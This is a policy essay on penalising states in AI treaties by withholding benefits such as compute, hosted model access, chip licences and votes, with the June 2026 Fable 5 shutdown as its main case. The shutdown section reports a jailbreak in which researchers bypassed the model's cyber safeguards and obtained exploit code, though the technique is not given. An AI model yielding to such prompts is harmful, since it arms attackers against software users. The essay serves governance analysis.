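# Suspending membership benefits and access to shared resources as penalties in AI treaties

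## What it means to penalise a state by withholding membership benefits

In April 2021 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took away Syria's vote, after the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah. Syria remained a member with all its duties under the ban on chemical weapons, and it regained its vote in July 2026, under a new government.

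States that join a treaty often receive benefits such as a vote, technical help, equipment or a place in a shared laboratory. If a member breaks the rules, the others can stop supplying them. This penalty has particular appeal for AI because a treaty on advanced AI could offer unusually valuable benefits, such as computing power, the use of powerful models and the results of safety research, and a provider can cut some of these off in seconds. It is much harder to say whether losing them would make a government change its behaviour. Nearly all the evidence comes from other fields, chiefly nuclear power, chemical weapons, shared science and the politics of regional organisations.

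### Penalties inside a regime and penalties outside it

A regime here means a treaty together with the organisation and rules that carry it out. Benefit suspension means responding to a member's violation by temporarily withholding something the regime itself provides. For example, an agency might stop sending laboratory equipment to a member it has caught cheating.

Suspension of rights affects a member's standing in the institution, meaning its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office. The state remains a member and the treaty still binds it. In the OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the member states suspended these three rights for Syria and left its obligations unchanged.

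Expulsion, which ends a state's membership against its will, is rare. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 over the attack on Finland, and few organisations have wanted to follow the example. Expelling a state from a treaty about dangerous technology may also put it beyond the reach of the organisation's inspectors. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, no state party can be deprived of its membership. Wasil (2024) writes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the OPCW can remove a member, but the convention gives it no such power.

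Trade sanctions, frozen bank accounts and air strikes differ from withholding membership benefits because they deprive a state of things that the regime never gave it, and governments can impose them without having a role in the regime. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, found that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations and reported this to the UN Security Council. Economic sanctions followed, and in Wasil's account these sanctions, which came from outside the agency, set off the negotiations behind the later nuclear deal.

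Whether withholding a good counts as suspending a membership benefit depends on whether a treaty promised it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China under its own export law, which is an outside measure because no treaty promised China the chips. If a treaty had promised them and the other members stopped shipments over a violation, that would be benefit suspension. The damage might be the same in both cases, but in the second the members would be withholding something they had promised, and its legality would depend on what the law allows a state to do about its own promises.

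### Access in exchange for restraint

Withholding a benefit works as a penalty only where the benefit was part of a bargain. The standard example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors check. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that already had nuclear weapons promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Governments still argue over whether this access is a right that others may not lawfully withhold.

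The bargain is older than the treaty. Since its founding in 1957, the IAEA has had two jobs, to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Its statute ties the two together project by project. A member that wants a research reactor, for example, may ask the agency for help in getting fuel, equipment or services. If the agency's Board of Governors approves the request, the member signs an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept safeguards, the agency's word for its checks. The agency may examine the reactor's design, require records and reports, and send inspectors, who are to have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If the member breaks the terms and does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board may stop the assistance and call for the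 return of materials and equipment.

So the offer, the condition and the penalty all existed before states negotiated the 1968 treaty. The treaty widened the safeguards. Under the statute, they cover the agency's own projects and whatever else states ask it to monitor, but the treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept them on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it.

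The statute also bars the agency from making its help subject to political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the statute. On paper, then, a member can lose assistance for breaking the rules but not for being unpopular.

The IAEA can stop assisting a member, and its General Conference of all members may suspend the rights of a persistent violator. Both are punishments of a sort, though it is unclear how much they matter. Wasil writes that the agency does not itself punish or discipline states that develop nuclear weapons illegally, and can only inspect, evaluate and refer the matter elsewhere, which is right for heavy penalties but not for these.

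The OPCW started work in 1997, later than the IAEA, and has 193 member states, according to DW. It checks that members have declared and destroyed their chemical weapons, and it can send inspectors at short notice to a member under suspicion. It has less to offer members than the IAEA. They can get some help with protection against chemical attack and with peaceful chemistry, but otherwise they mostly get a say in how the organisation runs and some assurance that their neighbours have disarmed. That assurance cannot serve as a penalty, because nobody can withhold it from one member alone.

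### What there is to withhold in AI

An AI treaty would offer different benefits, such as access to computing power, or compute. In practice, compute means specialised chips in large data centres. Developers need many of these chips both to train a new model and to run it for many users. Several states could jointly own or fund the chips and share time on them under agreed rules, an arrangement known as pooled compute.

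Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. A developer can share a model by handing over the weights or by offering hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's machines and the user sends requests and gets answers over a network. The two look alike to the user at first, but a provider can end hosted access by closing the user's account, whereas a user who has the weights can keep running the model.

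An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so a state that has lost its hosted access can fall back on it. Open-weight models are also a tool of diplomacy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A suspended state's outside option is everything it can still get from its own efforts, other suppliers or open-weight models, and the penalty is weaker when that option is better.

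States differ greatly in how much they might fear losing access. The United States and China are leading states, meaning that their own developers build the most capable models. A lagging state depends on others for advanced models or chips. Loss of access might well worry a lagging state, but it is much less clear why it should worry the United States.

### The five links

For a penalty of this kind to do its work, five things have to hold, and each depends on the one before it.

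1. The regime gives the member a benefit worth having.
2. Somebody has the power to withdraw it, in law and in practice.
3. Those who hold the power decide to use it.
4. The member suffers a real loss.
5. The loss changes what the member does.

The sections that follow take the links in roughly this order.

Withholding benefits can fail as a penalty at any step. A regime may offer nothing that its members could not buy elsewhere. It may also have given a benefit that it cannot take back. An agency can stop training a country's engineers, for example, but they will keep the knowledge they already have. Members may not agree to impose the penalty, since the decision depends on votes and alliances as much as on evidence. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, note that the OPCW had existed for 24 years before it first suspended a member's rights,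 which were Syria's. The loss may also be slight. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the Syrian penalty "largely symbolic", though it added that the measure sent a political signal. Even if the loss is serious, a government may continue the prohibited activity because it values that activity more than the benefit.

There is reason to be wary of arguments that establish only one link. If each of the five links held four times out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is roughly 0.33). Real links are surely not independent. For example, suppliers may be making money from a valuable benefit, and so may be slow to vote for cutting it off. Even so, a scheme can be quite good at every stage and still fail more often than it succeeds.

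The chain starts from an established violation, so it presupposes inspection good enough to find one. It also applies to threats. A member considering cheating can work through the five links in advance, conclude that it would lose something it values, and comply. The penalty has then worked without any suspension taking place. This makes the historical record awkward to use, because the suspensions that historians can count are cases in which the threat failed to deter.

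### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement penalises states by withholding membership benefits. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. States that ratify it are legally bound to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights and democratic values. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses, and because China took no part in it.

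According to Hoxtell's account of the negotiations, many EU governments and the European Commission cared more about bringing in a wide range of states than about an ambitious text, and the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility. The negotiators accepted loose obligations to get wide participation, as they had little else to offer. The convention has a mechanism for reviewing compliance, but it supplies no compute or models that a state could lose after a bad review. A treaty that did supply them might be able to include stricter obligations.

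The two leading states, the US and China, have a dialogue but no treaty. The title of Brookings' briefing paper for a July meeting, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), reflects the mood in the middle of the year. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before their next meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

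That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The only specific commitment to emerge was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent made it public in a television interview the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how this would work.

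None of this gives either side a benefit to suspend, with the possible exception of the incident channel. Closing that channel would be a strange punishment because the state that closed it would also stop receiving warnings. Access to advanced chips would be a far more natural thing to trade for restraint, but the United States has kept it out of negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the September talks did not cover export controls, and BigGo Finance reported that Washington tightened the controls just before Shenzhen. For now the United States restricts access to chips to stay ahead, which makes that access hard to offer as a reward for restraint.

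The two leading states, the US and China, may not need the promise of membership benefits to keep to limits on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, membership benefits would matter mainly for bringing in the lagging states and holding them to the rules.

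## What an AI regime could give its members and withdraw

A state that is behind in AI might join a treaty for computing power, cheap use of a good model, money or a say in the rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts what countries could share into three categories. Resources are what a developer needs to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Access means the use of finished systems. Financial proceeds are a share of AI companies' profits, or of the taxes on them.

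Much of the report concerns ways of spreading the gains from AI to poorer countries. It also discusses a more pragmatic reason for sharing them, which is that leading states could make benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement and following its rules. Using the list for penalties would require knowing who supplies each item, who wants it, and exactly what would stop on the day a suspension began.

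### Computing power and chips

Governments could supply pooled compute themselves. Dennis and colleagues compare this to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory whose cost many states share. States whose researchers have nothing comparable at home would gain the most. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union already fund public computing for researchers, but few poorer countries do.

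The operator could easily suspend a member by no longer accepting its jobs. But if the member paid for part of the machine, refusing it time would look much like confiscation, so the founding agreement would have to settle what happens to a suspended member's contribution.

Another advantage of pooled compute is that the operator can see some of what members do with it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could classify users' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model on shared machines. The data centre would then supply both the benefit and some evidence of violations, though only of those that take place there.

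The treaty would give members only permission to buy chips, which companies make and sell. A few of these companies control bottlenecks in the supply chain. Nvidia, for example, dominates the design of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print them. Governments use export licences to decide who may buy. Granting a licence costs a government no money, since the buyer pays for the chips, but the government may lose an advantage over a rival. Dennis and colleagues think leading states value their control over chips so highly that helping other governments buy them will often go against the leading states' interests.

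To withdraw the right, licensing offices in more than one country would have to start refusing applications again. The United States has had to coordinate its restrictions on China with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A single government that kept approving sales could undermine the penalty, and chips already delivered would stay where they were.

### The use of models

A handful of companies provide hosted access to the most advanced models, and almost every government, business and university has some use for it. The companies can withdraw it by closing accounts or blocking a country's users, as they already do. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, and Google and Anthropic excluded a similar set of countries. The companies were not enforcing an AI treaty, but a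 treaty could offer hosted access to the excluded countries as a reason to join.

The offer is weaker for everyone else, since they can buy the same models on the open market without signing anything. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads widely and quickly through ordinary commerce, and that warning applies most strongly here. They point to falling prices and to Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models, which users in more than 150 countries had downloaded hundreds of millions of times.

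Members could therefore penalize a violator only by withdrawing something that stays scarce outside the treaty. A low price might be one such benefit. In January 2025 a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries, so losing a subsidy would hurt members there. A treaty might also offer models that companies keep from general sale. But Dennis and colleagues warn that firms may hold back their most capable systems where exclusive use gives them an edge, and that governments will be most reluctant to share AI when it matters most to their security. Sharing could also narrow the gap between a leading and a lagging state, and the lagging state may then enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Leading states therefore have the most reason to withhold the models whose withdrawal would be the strongest penalty.

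### Research, warnings and technical help

Safety research and warnings about incidents would come from companies and from national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Every member, including the leading states, would want this information. The other members would withdraw it by taking the violator off the distribution list and no longer inviting its experts to joint tests.

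Withholding warnings as a penalty would usually be a mistake. A state that is not told about a new kind of AI-run cyberattack cannot help stop it from spreading to the states that withheld the warning. Dennis and colleagues mention a parallel in space, where the United States shares its tracking data with other governments, including China, to prevent satellite collisions. Research is easier to withhold, but doing so also has a drawback if the research helps developers build safer models. A state that has just broken the safety rules is probably the one the others would most want to read it.

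Technical assistance would come from the treaty organisation's own staff or from firms that it paid. States with few AI engineers would want it, and some would first need more basic help, such as with internet access. About a third of the world's people lack a reliable connection, and shared models and compute are of little use without one. Companies have begun to offer similar help. Microsoft and G42, an AI firm from the United Arab Emirates, planned a laboratory in Nairobi for local developers as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. To suspend a member's assistance, the organisation would cancel courses, recall advisers and halt new projects.

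### Money and votes

Poor countries might prefer cash to any of this, because they could spend it on AI or anything else. Dennis and colleagues discuss several ways to raise the money. Companies could pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. Governments could tax AI firms and increase their aid budgets, or an international fund could buy shares in the firms and pass on the dividends.

Donors would impose the penalty by stopping payment, but donors often fail to pay anyway. In 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Dennis and colleagues therefore expect recipients to be sceptical of new promises, and a government that doubts it will receive the money has little reason to fear losing it.

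Many of these benefits depend on one another. Data and training methods are of little use without chips, and chips are of little use to a country without engineers. Dennis and colleagues treat this as an obstacle, since a sharing scheme may have to supply several things at once to do any good. But it would help those imposing a penalty, because they could withdraw one item, probably compute, and the rest would lose much of their value.

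Votes and seats fall outside the three categories. Members need almost no resources to provide them, and can withdraw them by refusing to count a state's vote or seat its delegate. How much a lagging state would want a vote depends on what the vote controls, and proposals differ greatly on this. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation whose board would include states with and without advanced AI industries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give the United States and China the only seats on its regime's initial Executive Council. The council could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, so most members would have no council seat to lose and, at most, an invitation that could be withdrawn.

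### Dependence and coercion

Dennis and colleagues also warn that suppliers may use benefit sharing to coerce recipients. Once a country relies on foreign AI to run its hospitals or collect its taxes, say, the supplier can demand favours unrelated to safety, much as states that control oil or financial networks do now. A leading state could also break its promises, which might leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than if nobody had offered them.

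It is hard to see how a penalty of this kind could work without some of the dependence that causes concern, a tension Dennis and colleagues recognise. Anyone who wants poorer countries to control their own technology will see such leverage as a danger, though those who want influence over these countries may see it as the purpose of the arrangement.

One safeguard would be to agree beforehand which conduct would lose a member its benefits, who decides, and how the member gets them back. Without such an agreement, a lagging state has to trust that the supplier will never use a safety complaint as a pretext for withdrawing them. The state may reasonably prefer a worse model that it can run at home.

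### Reasons to join and penalties for cheating

A benefit that persuades a state to join a regime does not automatically work as a penalty once the state is a member. Suppose a treaty bars non-members from buying advanced chips. This gives outsiders a good reason to join. But a state that joins, buys its chips and then starts to cheat is still a member, and it will try hard to remain one because it enjoys the benefits of membership as well as whatever it gains by cheating. The ban does not affect it unless somebody has the power to treat it as a non-member.

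Of the proposals discussed here, the one by Trager and colleagues deals most directly with what members could gain and lose. They would create an International AI Organization to certify that a country's oversight of civilian AI meets minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries inputs such as specialised chips. Trager and colleagues expect the threat of exclusion to persuade states to join and to keep complying. It can do both because a country that loses its certificate faces the same restrictions as one that never had it.

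The certification proposal also addresses the problem that governments dislike enforcing penalties that cost them trade. After some lead time, a country could qualify for certification only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would therefore risk its own certificate. States, which normally have to act together to impose a penalty, would instead have to act together to avoid imposing one.

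Still, most trade in AI would exist without the treaty, so the members would be putting conditions on something states already have. This makes the benefit large without requiring anyone to pay for it, but the arrangement then depends on which states are members. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would have to stop importing goods with American AI anywhere in their supply chains, and it is hard to imagine them doing so. The certificate also covers a whole country, so if a government failed to supervise one laboratory, every AI exporter in the country could lose its foreign markets.

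The organisation would also monitor companies directly for states that lack the staff to do it. Suspending this service would always be unwise, because a violator's companies are the ones that most need monitoring.

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, Chips for Peace, is a simpler bargain. It is named after Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, the United States would propose an alliance of countries committed to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk frontier models away from non-members. Countries that took part would get access to the benefits of AI. Those terms are clear enough for a state deciding whether to join. But if a member cheats, it matters who decides that it has stopped taking part, and the United States would presumably have a large say because the alliance would be built around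 American technology.

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have the more drastic aim of halting progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Under Article I of their draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties would have to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. Membership would therefore give a state, in part, permission to keep using chips it may already own. Scher and colleagues add that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage states to join, and that economic sanctions may apply where stronger incentives are needed.

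The agreement's controls on chip exports are aimed mainly at states outside it. Parties commit to a process for resolving disputes, which is meant to limit unnecessary "Protective Actions". Members could respond to a rogue developer of superintelligence with diplomacy and sanctions first, then disrupt its work if necessary. These measures go well beyond withdrawing anything the regime supplies.

The voting rules create a more serious difficulty. The Executive Council can take proactive decisions only by consensus, and each of its members can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. As long as the United States and China are its only members, the council could not withdraw a benefit from either without that country's consent. If the two agreed, the council could easily discipline a lagging state. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of geopolitical realities,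 and neither country would be likely to sign without a veto. But it lets the two countries most able to build a superintelligence block any council penalty against themselves.

A regime could also withhold permission for particular projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes auditing the models, information security and governance of developers that exceed a threshold of training compute. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable. Under the narrower *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, states would report medium-sized training runs in advance, and the treaty body could refuse a run if its staff did not get enough access to the data.

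A refusal of this kind targets the dangerous activity and spares everyone else in the country, but it works only if the government obeys. A government that has decided to cheat will train the model without permission, and the treaty body will then need something else to withdraw. It will also need to know about the violation. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

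| Proposal | What members would get | Who would decide | What a violator would face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in AI products and chips; help with monitoring companies | The certifying organisation, with enforcement under national law | Exclusion from members' AI markets |
| Chips for Peace, as described by Dennis and colleagues | Access to the benefits of AI | An alliance of states, on an American initiative | Benefits depend on taking part |
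| Scher and colleagues | Security; AI infrastructure for permitted uses; supervised ownership of AI chips | The United States and China, by consensus | Dispute resolution, with "Protective Actions" and sanctions in reserve |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Permission to develop above the compute threshold, subject to audits | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development |

Trager and colleagues would enforce compliance mainly by withdrawing a benefit. In Chips for Peace and the draft by Scher and colleagues, the benefits are mainly a reason to join. Drafters could easily turn these benefits into penalties on paper, but they would have to name the benefit, the violation that forfeits it and the body that decides.

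### Benefits that belong to companies

Companies, not states, own most AI chips and models. Governments can supply votes, money and advice themselves, but a treaty body could cut off a member's access to hosted chips or models only if a government had already bought that access for the members or passed a law requiring the provider to follow the body's decisions. Trager and colleagues accept this and leave enforcement to each participating state's domestic law.

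Events in June 2026 gave some idea of how far a government can control access to a company's AI models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it could no longer provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person without a licence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Rasser reports that the company concluded it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

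So a leading state already has the legal means to cut off foreigners at short notice. But the order was very blunt. In practice it cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and it did not target a particular country for wrongdoing. Rasser blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for evaluating security risks, and wants the United States to create a review agency by statute. To suspend a single member, a treaty body would need a government that could issue a more precise order and a provider that could distinguish that member's users from others.

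Pooled compute avoids some of this difficulty, because the members would own or rent the machines. For models, a government could buy a block of use in advance and let the treaty body allocate it. The government could also require a company to obey suspension decisions as a condition of its export licence. The company would then lose customers whenever the members suspended somebody's access, and would no doubt ask for compensation or lobby against the penalty.

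States that follow the rules also have reason to worry about who owns the benefits. If a company can drop a country for commercial reasons, or a government can stop a model for its own reasons, a member may lose access without having violated anything. The threat of suspension gives a state a reason to comply only if complying lets it keep the benefits. The governments behind a treaty would therefore have to require suppliers to keep serving compliant members as firmly as they require them to cut off violators. The duty to keep serving members might well cost companies more than the duty to cut off violators.

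## Access that can be switched off and transfers that cannot be undone

A revocable benefit is one whose value to the recipient ends, or soon fades, when the provider stops supplying it. Hosted access is the clearest example, while a downloaded model is nearly irrevocable. The table lists six benefits that an AI treaty might offer, starting with the most revocable. The times are rough estimates, except the one for hosted access, which is based on a real case, an American order in June 2026.

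| Benefit | Time from decision to loss | What the state keeps | Who else is hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted access to a model | Hours | Past answers, and anything built with them | The provider, and users elsewhere if the cut is imprecise |
| Rented or pooled compute | Hours to days | Models it has already trained and copied out | Partners in joint projects |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Weeks or months, until the current licence ends | Idle chips | Anyone who rents those chips |
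| Chips sold outright | Years, as the chips age | Working chips | Chip makers, who lose later sales |
| Copied model weights | Never, though newer models overtake the copy | A working model | Hardly anyone |
| Trained people and published knowledge | Never | The skill | Colleagues abroad whose exchanges end |

A member can sometimes turn a benefit that can be switched off (top of the table) into one that cannot be taken back (bottom). One method is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as almost certainly how Chinese laboratories closed much of the gap with American ones. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it runs on the member's own machines. A member can also train a model on pooled compute and keep a copy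 of the weights. The operator could require that weights stay on site, though a member that had helped pay for the facility might reasonably object.

Withholding updates from a state that holds a copied model can take away much of the model's commercial value, but it does not make the model less dangerous. Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the company Sakana AI, argues that a technical lead in AI can vanish within months (Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*). If he is right, the state will soon have an outdated product, and its businesses will suffer. But this does not help if the other members are worried about what the model can do, because a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so in five years.

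### Chips that need a renewable licence

Nobody can easily take back chips after selling them, so some researchers want to build the means of stopping them into the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include "offline licensing" in their plan for a global pause on the largest training runs. A licensed chip would work only while it held a valid digital permit. The system is "offline" because the chip checks the permit itself, with no connection to the authority that issued it. In outline, it could work like this:

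1. The manufacturer builds a small security processor into each AI chip. The processor holds an identity unique to that chip and a public key, which lets it recognise the licensing authority's digital signature.
2. The chip's owner asks the authority for a licence.
3. The authority checks that the owner's country is in good standing. It then signs a short file that names the chip and sets a limit, either an expiry date or a number of calculations.
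4. The owner loads the file, and the security processor checks the signature and unlocks the chip. Nobody can forge a licence without the authority's private signing key, and a serial number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice.
5. The security processor keeps track of the limit. When the chip reaches it, the processor stops the chip or slows it drastically until the owner loads a new licence.

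To suspend a member, the authority would decline to sign its next licences, and no inspector would have to enter the country. The member would lose computing capacity gradually. If licences lasted 90 days and a member had 90,000 chips with renewal dates spread evenly, 1,000 chips would stop each day, and half would still be running after 45 days. A member that planned to cheat would try to renew as many licences as possible beforehand. If the licence limited calculations instead of days, the chip would not need a tamper-proof clock, but the member could save up its allowance for a prohibited training run.

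Shorter licences would make the penalty take effect sooner. They would also make every member more vulnerable to disruptions at the authority, since a cyberattack that kept it from signing new licences for a week could stop the chips of states that had done nothing wrong.

The technology is not ready for this use. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged in September 2025 that not all of their mechanisms could be deployed yet, particularly those that require changes to hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain some of the difficulty in *Part III* of a study of security processors for AI chips. Commercial security modules exist, but their designers had less determined attackers in mind than a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Chip companies rush products to market, and buyers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. Protection against physical tampering is also a less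 established science than cryptography.

Aarne and Petrie think an international body could set up a basic system fairly quickly and a very secure one given enough time. The body would have to monitor the factories as well as the chips. They suggest, for example, taking apart and testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The transition would also be long, because a licence system built into new chips does not affect the ordinary chips that states already own.

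### The Canadian reactor in India

Nuclear suppliers have faced this difference since the 1950s. A supplier can stop delivering reactor fuel, but the recipient keeps the reactor and the people who have learned to run it.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. The United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist and the agreement provided for no inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960. Its used fuel contained plutonium, which Indian engineers extracted at a plant they had built nearby. In 1971 Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied facilities to develop a nuclear explosive. On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS.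 The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976. This delayed a second power reactor in Rajasthan, which Canadian engineers had been helping to build. Indian engineers finished the reactor, which was in service by 1981, and went on to build others of the same general type. CIRUS kept running until 2010. Canada could make India's next steps slower and more expensive, but it could not recover CIRUS, the plutonium or the training.

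Fuel gave suppliers more leverage, but only to a limited extent. The Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai, ran on enriched uranium from the United States. After Congress tightened export rules in 1978, the American supply ended, and in 1982 France agreed to provide the fuel instead. So withdrawing even a highly revocable benefit can become a weaker penalty if another supplier replaces it.

A more ambitious remedy is the IAEA's power, under Article XII of its statute, to take back what it supplied for a project if the state breaks the terms. This power did not cover CIRUS, which Canada had supplied directly to India. Even where the power applies, the agency has no troops to enforce it, so the offending government would have to let someone in to collect the items. The government might hand over fresh fuel, but a reactor that has run for ten years will not be shipped back, because it is radioactive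 and set in concrete.

Workers could load a rack of AI chips onto a lorry in an afternoon, which makes a treaty clause requiring their return more practical. But the chips would also be easy to hide, so the clause would be of little use unless inspectors knew how many the member had.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

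The US government learned of the Amazon report and acted on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

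The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models remained available. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

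This was a domestic export control, not a treaty penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The case is still the best available evidence of what happens when a government orders a provider to cut off a hosted model.

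The provider cut off access quickly. A script by the programmer Simon Willison, which sent the model a greeting about once a minute, got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 (Willison (2026)), four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. A provider that had prepared for such an order could presumably have acted faster.

Precision was much worse, though a treaty body would have an easier task. The June order required Anthropic to distinguish a Canadian in Ohio from the American next door. A body that suspended a whole country could ask providers to block it, as several already do with countries they choose not to serve. Some users would get round the block through a foreign network or a reseller. Greenberg Traurig also points out that many people use a model without logging in to it, through office software or automated agents that pass requests along. A ministry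 in a suspended state might depend on a model inside a product bought from a firm in a third country.

Providers can target individual users precisely when they know who those users are. The French AI and Digital Council mentions Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025 and has lost access to American digital services. Cutting off named officials or laboratories might therefore be more practical than cutting off everyone who holds a certain passport.

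The harm to others was considerable. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost access to it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They included health, power and water organisations (Arab News, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

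The order's effect is less clear. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also stops more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models. But it also found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including several of its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The order put pressure on the company, which could change its safeguards, but it also cut off foreign users, who could do nothing to regain access.

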